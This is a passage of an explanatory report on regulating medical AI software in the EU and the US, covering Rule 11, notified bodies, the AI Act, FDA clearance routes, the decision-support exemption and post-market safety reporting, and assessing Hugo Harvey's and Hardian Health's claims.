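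Prof. Valmed also shows that, for at least one product, the obstacles were easier to overcome than Harvey and his co-authors had expected. They were right that a manufacturer would need to restrict the model's users and sources. In his later interview on *Global Perspectives on Digital Health*, Harvey predicted that the first approved LLMs would appear limited, as Prof. Valmed does, and that their scope would grow as companies learned how to demonstrate safety.

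A hospital can't learn from the CE mark how often the software's answers are right. The EU requires manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and Class III devices, but not for Class IIb software. Outsiders therefore know that a notified body accepted the evidence, but they can't necessarily examine it.

### What a notified body checks

For software in Class IIa or above, the notified body examines both the company and the product. Its auditors check that the QMS works in practice, for example by following a customer's complaint from the first email to the corrected software. Its reviewers read the technical file, which describes the design, testing, risks and cybersecurity. They review the file for every Class III device but for only a sample of a manufacturer's Class IIa devices. A certificate lasts up to five years, and the auditors return at least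 once a year.

The file includes a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer argues that the product is safe and works as claimed. The maker of software that reads mammograms, for example, has to show that the patterns the software detects are associated with cancer, that it detects them accurately, and that it works on the kind of women who attend screening. Under MDCG 2019-11, a manufacturer that lacks clinical evidence for a medical claim may not put a CE mark on the product or make the claim.

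This does not always require a new trial. In another Hardian Health article, Ankeet Tanna separates products that need a clinical investigation from those with an indirect benefit, for which non-clinical evidence may be enough. Software that measures the volume of the heart on a scan is a plausible example of indirect benefit, because the measurement helps patients only when a doctor uses it. The manufacturer can test the software's accuracy on stored scans. By contrast, an app that claims to relieve depression needs evidence that patients who use it get better. The EU MDR lets manufacturers argue that clinical data are not appropriate for a device, but they have to justify this to the notified body.

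Harvey thinks companies are too timid about the higher classes. He praises Skin Analytics, whose Class III software assesses skin lesions without a human in the loop. He says that reaching Class III is "not actually that much harder" than reaching Class II. He has far more experience with certification than most founders, and a company that already has good evidence may find the extra step manageable. But software that works alone needs stronger evidence than software that advises a doctor, and a small firm may not be able to pay for the studies.

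### Is the delay the law's fault?

In the same interview, Harvey says that an audit costs £50,000 to £100,000 and that companies may wait up to a year to get one. He blames a shortage of notified bodies, not the regulations. When the EU MDR came in, companies with old certificates had to apply again alongside everyone with a new product, which he estimates doubled the volume regulators had expected. He admits he wrongly predicted that manufacturers would be ready.

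The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) supports much of this account. The Commission says there were very few notified bodies at the start, which created bottlenecks, and that many manufacturers were unprepared. The EU has since extended the deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class. Harvey overstates how much warning companies had. He says the law came into force about seven years after it was proposed in 2017, but the EU adopted it in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021.

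But the Commission also blames the law. It says several requirements are out of proportion to the risks devices pose, and that manufacturers can't predict how long certification will take. The EU now has 51 notified bodies for medical devices, up from the roughly 20 Harvey counted in 2021, but the Commission still thinks reform is urgent. It is arguing for its own reform bill, but it also proposed the current law, so it has little reason to exaggerate that law's faults.

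The notified bodies' limited capacity is hard to separate from the law, because Rule 11 creates work for them. Each app that moves from Class I to Class IIa needs an audit that it did not need before. Harvey proposes more government money for regulators, but this would not directly shorten the wait for audits, because notified bodies are mostly independent companies funded by manufacturers' fees. Their main difficulty is finding enough qualified reviewers.

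### The argument over Rule 11

Critics say the rule treats too many harmless products as risky. OpenRegulatory, which sells software and advice to device makers, calls the position of Class I software a "mess" and says the 2025 guidance didn't fix it by adding another Class I example. The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that the rule has covered most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. An audit at Harvey's prices could cost more than a small company expects to earn from such an app. The company might then abandon the app, or remove the medical claims and sell it as a wellness product, which nobody checks.

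The best defence of the rule is that software makers are poorly placed to judge the indirect harm their products can do. An asthma diary seems harmless, but it could tell someone that their breathing is fine when they need to go to hospital. Harvey is closer to this side. He says that medical AI potentially "feels a bit safer" in Europe than in the US, but he gives no figures on harm to support this.

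Both sides have a point because Rule 11 classifies software by how bad the harm could be but not by how likely it is. Almost any health app could conceivably contribute to a death. A rule that took likelihood into account would separate the asthma diary from the stroke program more sensibly, but manufacturers would have an incentive to underestimate it, so someone outside the company would still have to check the estimate.

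### The proposed change

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the EU MDR, including Rule 11. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a Commission official said the aim was to match software's class more closely to its clinical risk and avoid classifying it too high. Software that dropped to Class I would no longer need a notified body.

Lawyers disagree about whether this would happen. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* says the new wording is meant to let more software into Class I, but that it is unclear how far it would succeed. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, however, argues that the amendment largely confirms that almost all medical device software is at least Class IIa. A start-up with a symptom checker therefore cannot yet count on avoiding an audit.

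Other parts of the reform may do more to reduce the delays Harvey describes. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists an end to fixed five-year recertification, more predictable timelines at notified bodies and special routes for breakthrough devices. Fewer routine renewals would give reviewers more time for new products, whatever happens to Rule 11.

None of this is law yet, and the existing Rule 11 applies until the new one takes effect. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final version.

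### How the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second set of requirements. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as "high-risk" if it needs a notified body's review. Software in Class IIa or above needs that review, so Rule 11 also largely determines which software is high-risk. This is why Harvey and Pogose say an AI summariser would be high-risk in the EU.

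Manufacturers of high-risk AI will have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. The notified body would check these together with the device requirements. The 2024 Act set August 2027 as the date these duties would start to apply to medical devices, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to another year. In late 2026, AI software that reads mammograms therefore needs a certificate under the EU MDR but does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation, already apply but affect few medical products.

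Harvey used to think the Act went too far. He objected to a requirement that training data be representative and complete, since nobody could prove that a dataset was complete. After using the Act with clients, he decided it was "not that bad" and that the data only had to be complete enough for the task. The wording supports his second reading, because the Act requires completeness as far as possible and in view of the intended purpose. He is less accurate on penalties. The maximum fine of €35 million he mentions, or 7% of worldwide turnover if higher, is for banned uses of AI. The limit for breaches of the high-risk requirements is €15 million or 3%.

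The Commission's device proposal would also amend the AI Act by moving medical devices to a part of the Act's annex where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could later add similar requirements to device law. If Parliament and the governments accept this, the maker of the mammogram reader may never have to comply with the high-risk rules in their present form.

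## Which FDA routes are open to AI software, and what does Harvey say happens after clearance?

In the US, manufacturers apply directly to the FDA rather than to an independent auditor. Every manufacturer must follow the agency's quality rules and report serious incidents. The review before sale depends on the product's risk class and on whether a similar product already exists.

### Three routes to the American market

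Most AI software takes the 510(k) route, which is mainly for moderate-risk devices in Class II. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions about safety. The maker of a new mammogram reader might test it on stored scans and show that it performs as well as the predicate, often without a new clinical trial.

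The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own requirements, and the product can serve as a predicate for others. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting the image. Two later products of the same type, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, could use the 510(k) route.

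High-risk (Class III) devices need premarket approval. The manufacturer has to prove that its own product is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and can't rely on a comparison with an existing device.

The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In an earlier count of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, 668 had gone through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

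Harvey told *Global Perspectives on Digital Health* that companies choose 510(k) because it is quick and cheap, then find that they can claim only what an existing product already does. The figures support his view that few AI devices are new kinds of device, although he was wrong to believe that none had gone through premarket approval. He also associates 510(k) with software that keeps a human in the loop, but AEYE-DS was cleared through 510(k) and works without one. Once a company has taken an ambitious product through De Novo, competitors can follow by the easier 510(k) route.

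He adds that a company may damage its patents by telling a federal agency that its product is the same as someone else's. He mentions lost court cases but doesn't name them. American courts generally treat equivalence under device law and under patent law as separate questions. An opponent may still try to quote the submission, so having a patent lawyer read it first is sensible.

### Is diagnostic software in Class III?

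In 2017 the FDA put software that helps to diagnose suspected cancers on scans in Class II, when it authorised the breast MRI program QuantX through De Novo. It did the same in 2018 for software that both finds and diagnoses abnormalities such as fractures. In 2020 it moved several kinds of software that only mark suspicious areas from Class III to Class II. So when Harvey and Pogose wrote in their 2023 article on the imaginary MedGPT that computer-aided diagnosis systems were "likely to be Class III" in the US, this was already out of date for most radiology software.

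The remark makes more sense for MedGPT itself. American law automatically puts a new kind of device in Class III until the FDA reclassifies it, usually through De Novo. Harvey and Pogose expected that MedGPT might need De Novo, and a similar product probably still would, because the Congressional Research Service could find no authorised device that used generative AI as of June 2026. The FDA had given RecovryAI's patient-facing application "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers but is not permission to sell.

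### Updating software after clearance

The FDA reviews a single version of the software, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, US law has allowed predetermined change control plans, which work much like those in Britain's draft regulations. The manufacturer includes the plan in its application and explains how it will test each change.

For example, a plan to retrain the mammogram reader might let the maker release a new version only if it reached a stated accuracy. The maker would still need a new submission for the software to clear scans without a radiologist.

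Harvey and Pogose described these plans in 2023 as a hope for the future. The FDA published its final recommendations for AI devices in August 2025. The plans don't solve the problem of suppliers replacing a language model without warning, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance a change it doesn't know about.

### The exemption for decision-support software

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, provided it meets four criteria. In Hardian Health's article on scribes, Harvey and Pogose found that AI summarisers met only one. The table compares their answers with the current guidance (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026) and with what officials said at a public meeting in March (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

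| To be exempt, software must | Harvey and Pogose on summarisers | FDA's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals from tests or sensors | Not met, because the record or conversation may contain data from them | A written radiology report or a single lab result is medical information, not an image or signal |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Met | Discharge summaries are one example of such information |
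| Support or give recommendations to a clinician | Not met, because they only summarise | "Patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" can meet this |
| Let the clinician check the basis for a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software | Not met, because users aren't meant to reread everything | Software that uses an LLM may meet this |

Harvey and Pogose are probably wrong about images if the summariser reads only text. The guidance contradicts their point about recommendations less than the table suggests. Its examples under "discharge papers" are software that recommends assessments before a patient leaves and software that gathers possible aftercare instructions, neither of which summarises the whole hospital stay.

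Their best point is about checking, but a product that linked each sentence to its source passage would have a better case for exemption.

They also say that the FDA confirmed their scoring in its replies to 513(g) requests, the formal way to ask how it would classify a product. Those replies are not public, and they predate the 2026 revision. Harvey told the podcast that he hears regulators' views on calls with clients but can't repeat them publicly, and that he wants regulators to publish anonymised versions.

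### Does failing the exemption make software a device?

Harvey and Pogose conclude that summarisers "must be considered as medical devices" in the US. Their conclusion has the same gap as their British and EU argument, because failing the four criteria rules out only one possible exemption. An appointment-booking program also fails them, since it makes no treatment recommendations, but it isn't a device. At the March meeting, FDA officials described the regulated functions as those that meet the legal definition of a device and also fail at least one criterion.

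That definition is close to the British one. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, explains that the FDA can judge a product's intended use from its design, its advertising and the circumstances of its sale. So, as in Britain, a disclaimer may not be enough to keep a product from being classed as a medical device.

The 2016 law also exempts administrative support software, wellness products, electronic patient records, and software that stores or displays data. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation tools as administrative support. Such a tool would not need to meet the four criteria. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, expects software that only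 transcribes clinical notes to fall outside FDA oversight.

The FDA's view of software that selects and rewords is less clear. The agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but the paper does not explain which functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). Harvey and Pogose may be right about some summarisers, but the four criteria aren't enough to prove it.

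### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected software to give a list of options. It now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

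One of the new examples, which is close to the products Harvey and Pogose discuss, is a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. If the program analysed the scan itself, the FDA would still regulate it, as it does the mammogram reader.

In Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, Ankeet Tanna gives the firm's narrow interpretation of the change. Tanna says the FDA still expects a list of the appropriate options but accepts that some lists have one item. A manufacturer can't leave out other reasonable treatments, and the FDA keeps the right to intervene.

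Tanna also notes that software for urgent decisions is still not exempt, though some people think it is. The FDA only moved that restriction from the criterion on recommendations to the one on checking them, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to check. The FDA's examples of regulated devices still include a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

Covington also concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) lists the discharge papers example from the earlier version, so Tanna is less accurate in presenting it as a further step.

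The exemption covers only software for professionals. A symptom checker for patients isn't exempt, although the FDA has other policies under which it doesn't regulate some low-risk patient apps.

### Harvey's praise for the FDA and his warnings

Harvey calls the FDA "the best" regulator at giving guidance on new technology. He likes its published list of products that are legally devices but pose so little risk that the agency doesn't enforce the rules for them. He also praises its public summaries of authorised devices, which state the intended use and the performance the company reported, details the British register leaves out.

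But the summaries often leave out important details. The study of 691 devices found that 47% of the summaries did not report the study design and 96% did not describe the patients' demographics. Only 24% gave the software's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it detects. A hospital can usually learn what an American product is for, but often not how well it works or who the company tested it on.

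In the same 2025 interview, Harvey warned that sudden layoffs at the FDA had left companies with nobody to handle their submissions. The government had announced about 3,500 job cuts that March and said it would spare device reviewers, but the agency had already dismissed some reviewers in February and then asked some of them back. The FDA continued to authorise AI devices, and its list grew from 1,016 in January 2025 to about 1,450 by June 2026, though these totals don't show how long companies waited or how carefully reviewers worked.

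Harvey also feared that the FDA might "turn a blind eye" to much medical AI, and that patients would bear the consequences, especially through breaches of their data. The FDA has taken some steps towards lighter regulation. It loosened its guidance on wellness products and on decision-support software on the same day. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on either. The next day, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. An article on JD Supra, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, calls the changes "a significant shift". The Congressional Research Service describes the approach more cautiously as "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases, and adds that the FDA had been considering exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

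So far this is much less than the "wild west" Harvey feared, because software that analyses scans still generally needs authorisation. But Harvey praises the FDA's power to choose not to enforce its rules, and the January change uses that same power. Publishing the policy lets companies and hospitals see how the rules apply to them, but unreviewed products still lack an outside check.

### What Hardian found in the safety reports

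Harvey and Pogose wrote in the MedGPT article that a manufacturer must monitor its product for as long as it is on sale, which for a chatbot could mean auditing billions of answers. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a 2026 article from Harvey's firm, Hardian Health, examines how much monitoring appears in US safety records.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report. The FDA publishes these reports, along with a database of recalls. A recall can be a software correction that leaves the product on the market.

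The author selected stand-alone software from the FDA's list of just over 1,500 authorised AI devices. The author then used Hardian's own database, HaRi, to find the adverse event reports and recalls for each product code (the FDA's label for a type of device).

| Type of software | Adverse event reports | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Heart blood-flow simulation (PJA) | 137 | 0 |
| Radiotherapy planning (MUJ) | 136 | 45 |
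| Radiology image processing (LLZ) | 106 | 10 |
| Seven other codes with at least one report | 9 | 0 |
| Ten codes covering 244 devices | 0 | 0 |

Many of the reports came from two careful manufacturers. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, reported small problems more than 90 times, and HeartFlow reported cases in which its blood-flow software might have missed disease. The code for image processing covers over 2,000 products, of which only 160 use AI, so some of the 106 reports under that code may not involve AI.

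The 244 devices without a report or recall include software that finds cancers, detects fractures and moves urgent scans up the queue. The article calls them all radiology devices, but 18 are for endoscopy and two for pathology. That still leaves 224 radiology devices without a report, which is a striking result. The article also says that the 244 include all the complex stand-alone radiology AI, but QuantX, the breast MRI program, has a report.

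Harvey considers three explanations. He rejects the first, that hospitals aren't using the software, because American radiologists say they are. He rejects the second, that the software never fails, because even a program that is 95% accurate is wrong 5% of the time. He therefore concludes that manufacturers and users don't report the errors they see. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is informal comments from radiologists rather than a survey.

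Not every wrong answer from the software has to be reported, because a radiologist may catch the mistake before it affects the patient. If software that reads mammograms is supposed to find 90% of cancers, a single miss may not count as a malfunction either. A hospital should report a miss that contributes to serious harm, but it can only do that if someone connects the harm to the software.

Harvey wants manufacturers to review their products regularly, report possible harm and add a one-click button for reporting errors. He says hospitals should audit their AI and report problems in aggregate if they can't report each one. He also wants the FDA to simplify its reporting website, let software send reports to it directly and consider requiring periodic safety reports, as the EU does. Hardian sells help with post-market surveillance, but the proposals are reasonable. Congress has also asked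 the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI after sale.

### Why other studies found more problems

Two academic studies found more recalls or adverse events. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices had 182 recalls between them, 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. The study of 691 devices linked 36 devices to 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death.

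Much of the difference could be because Hardian looked only at stand-alone software, while the academic studies also included machines with AI inside them. Some of the recalls in the study of 691 devices were for a weak battery, a probe handle that might crack and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, which are problems that a program that only reads scans could not have.

The counting methods also differ. Lee and colleagues counted each recall-device pair, so one fault that affected three products would count three times. Hardian searched by product code, which includes products without AI, and covered a later period. Nobody has separated the stand-alone software in the academic data, so scope may not explain the whole gap.

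Recorded problems were rare in the studies. About 94% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study had no recall, and about 95% of the 691 devices had no adverse event report.

These counts can't show which software is safest. They don't include how often hospitals used each product, so ten reports from a million scans could look worse than one report from a thousand. Anyone can submit a report, and the device may not have caused the problem. A manufacturer that looks hard for errors, as HeartFlow does, will also appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

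To measure how often a mammogram reader misses cancer, a hospital would have to compare the reader's results with the cancers diagnosed over the next year or two. Hardian's proposal for regular hospital audits comes closer to this than its one-click button, which can only record mistakes somebody notices.
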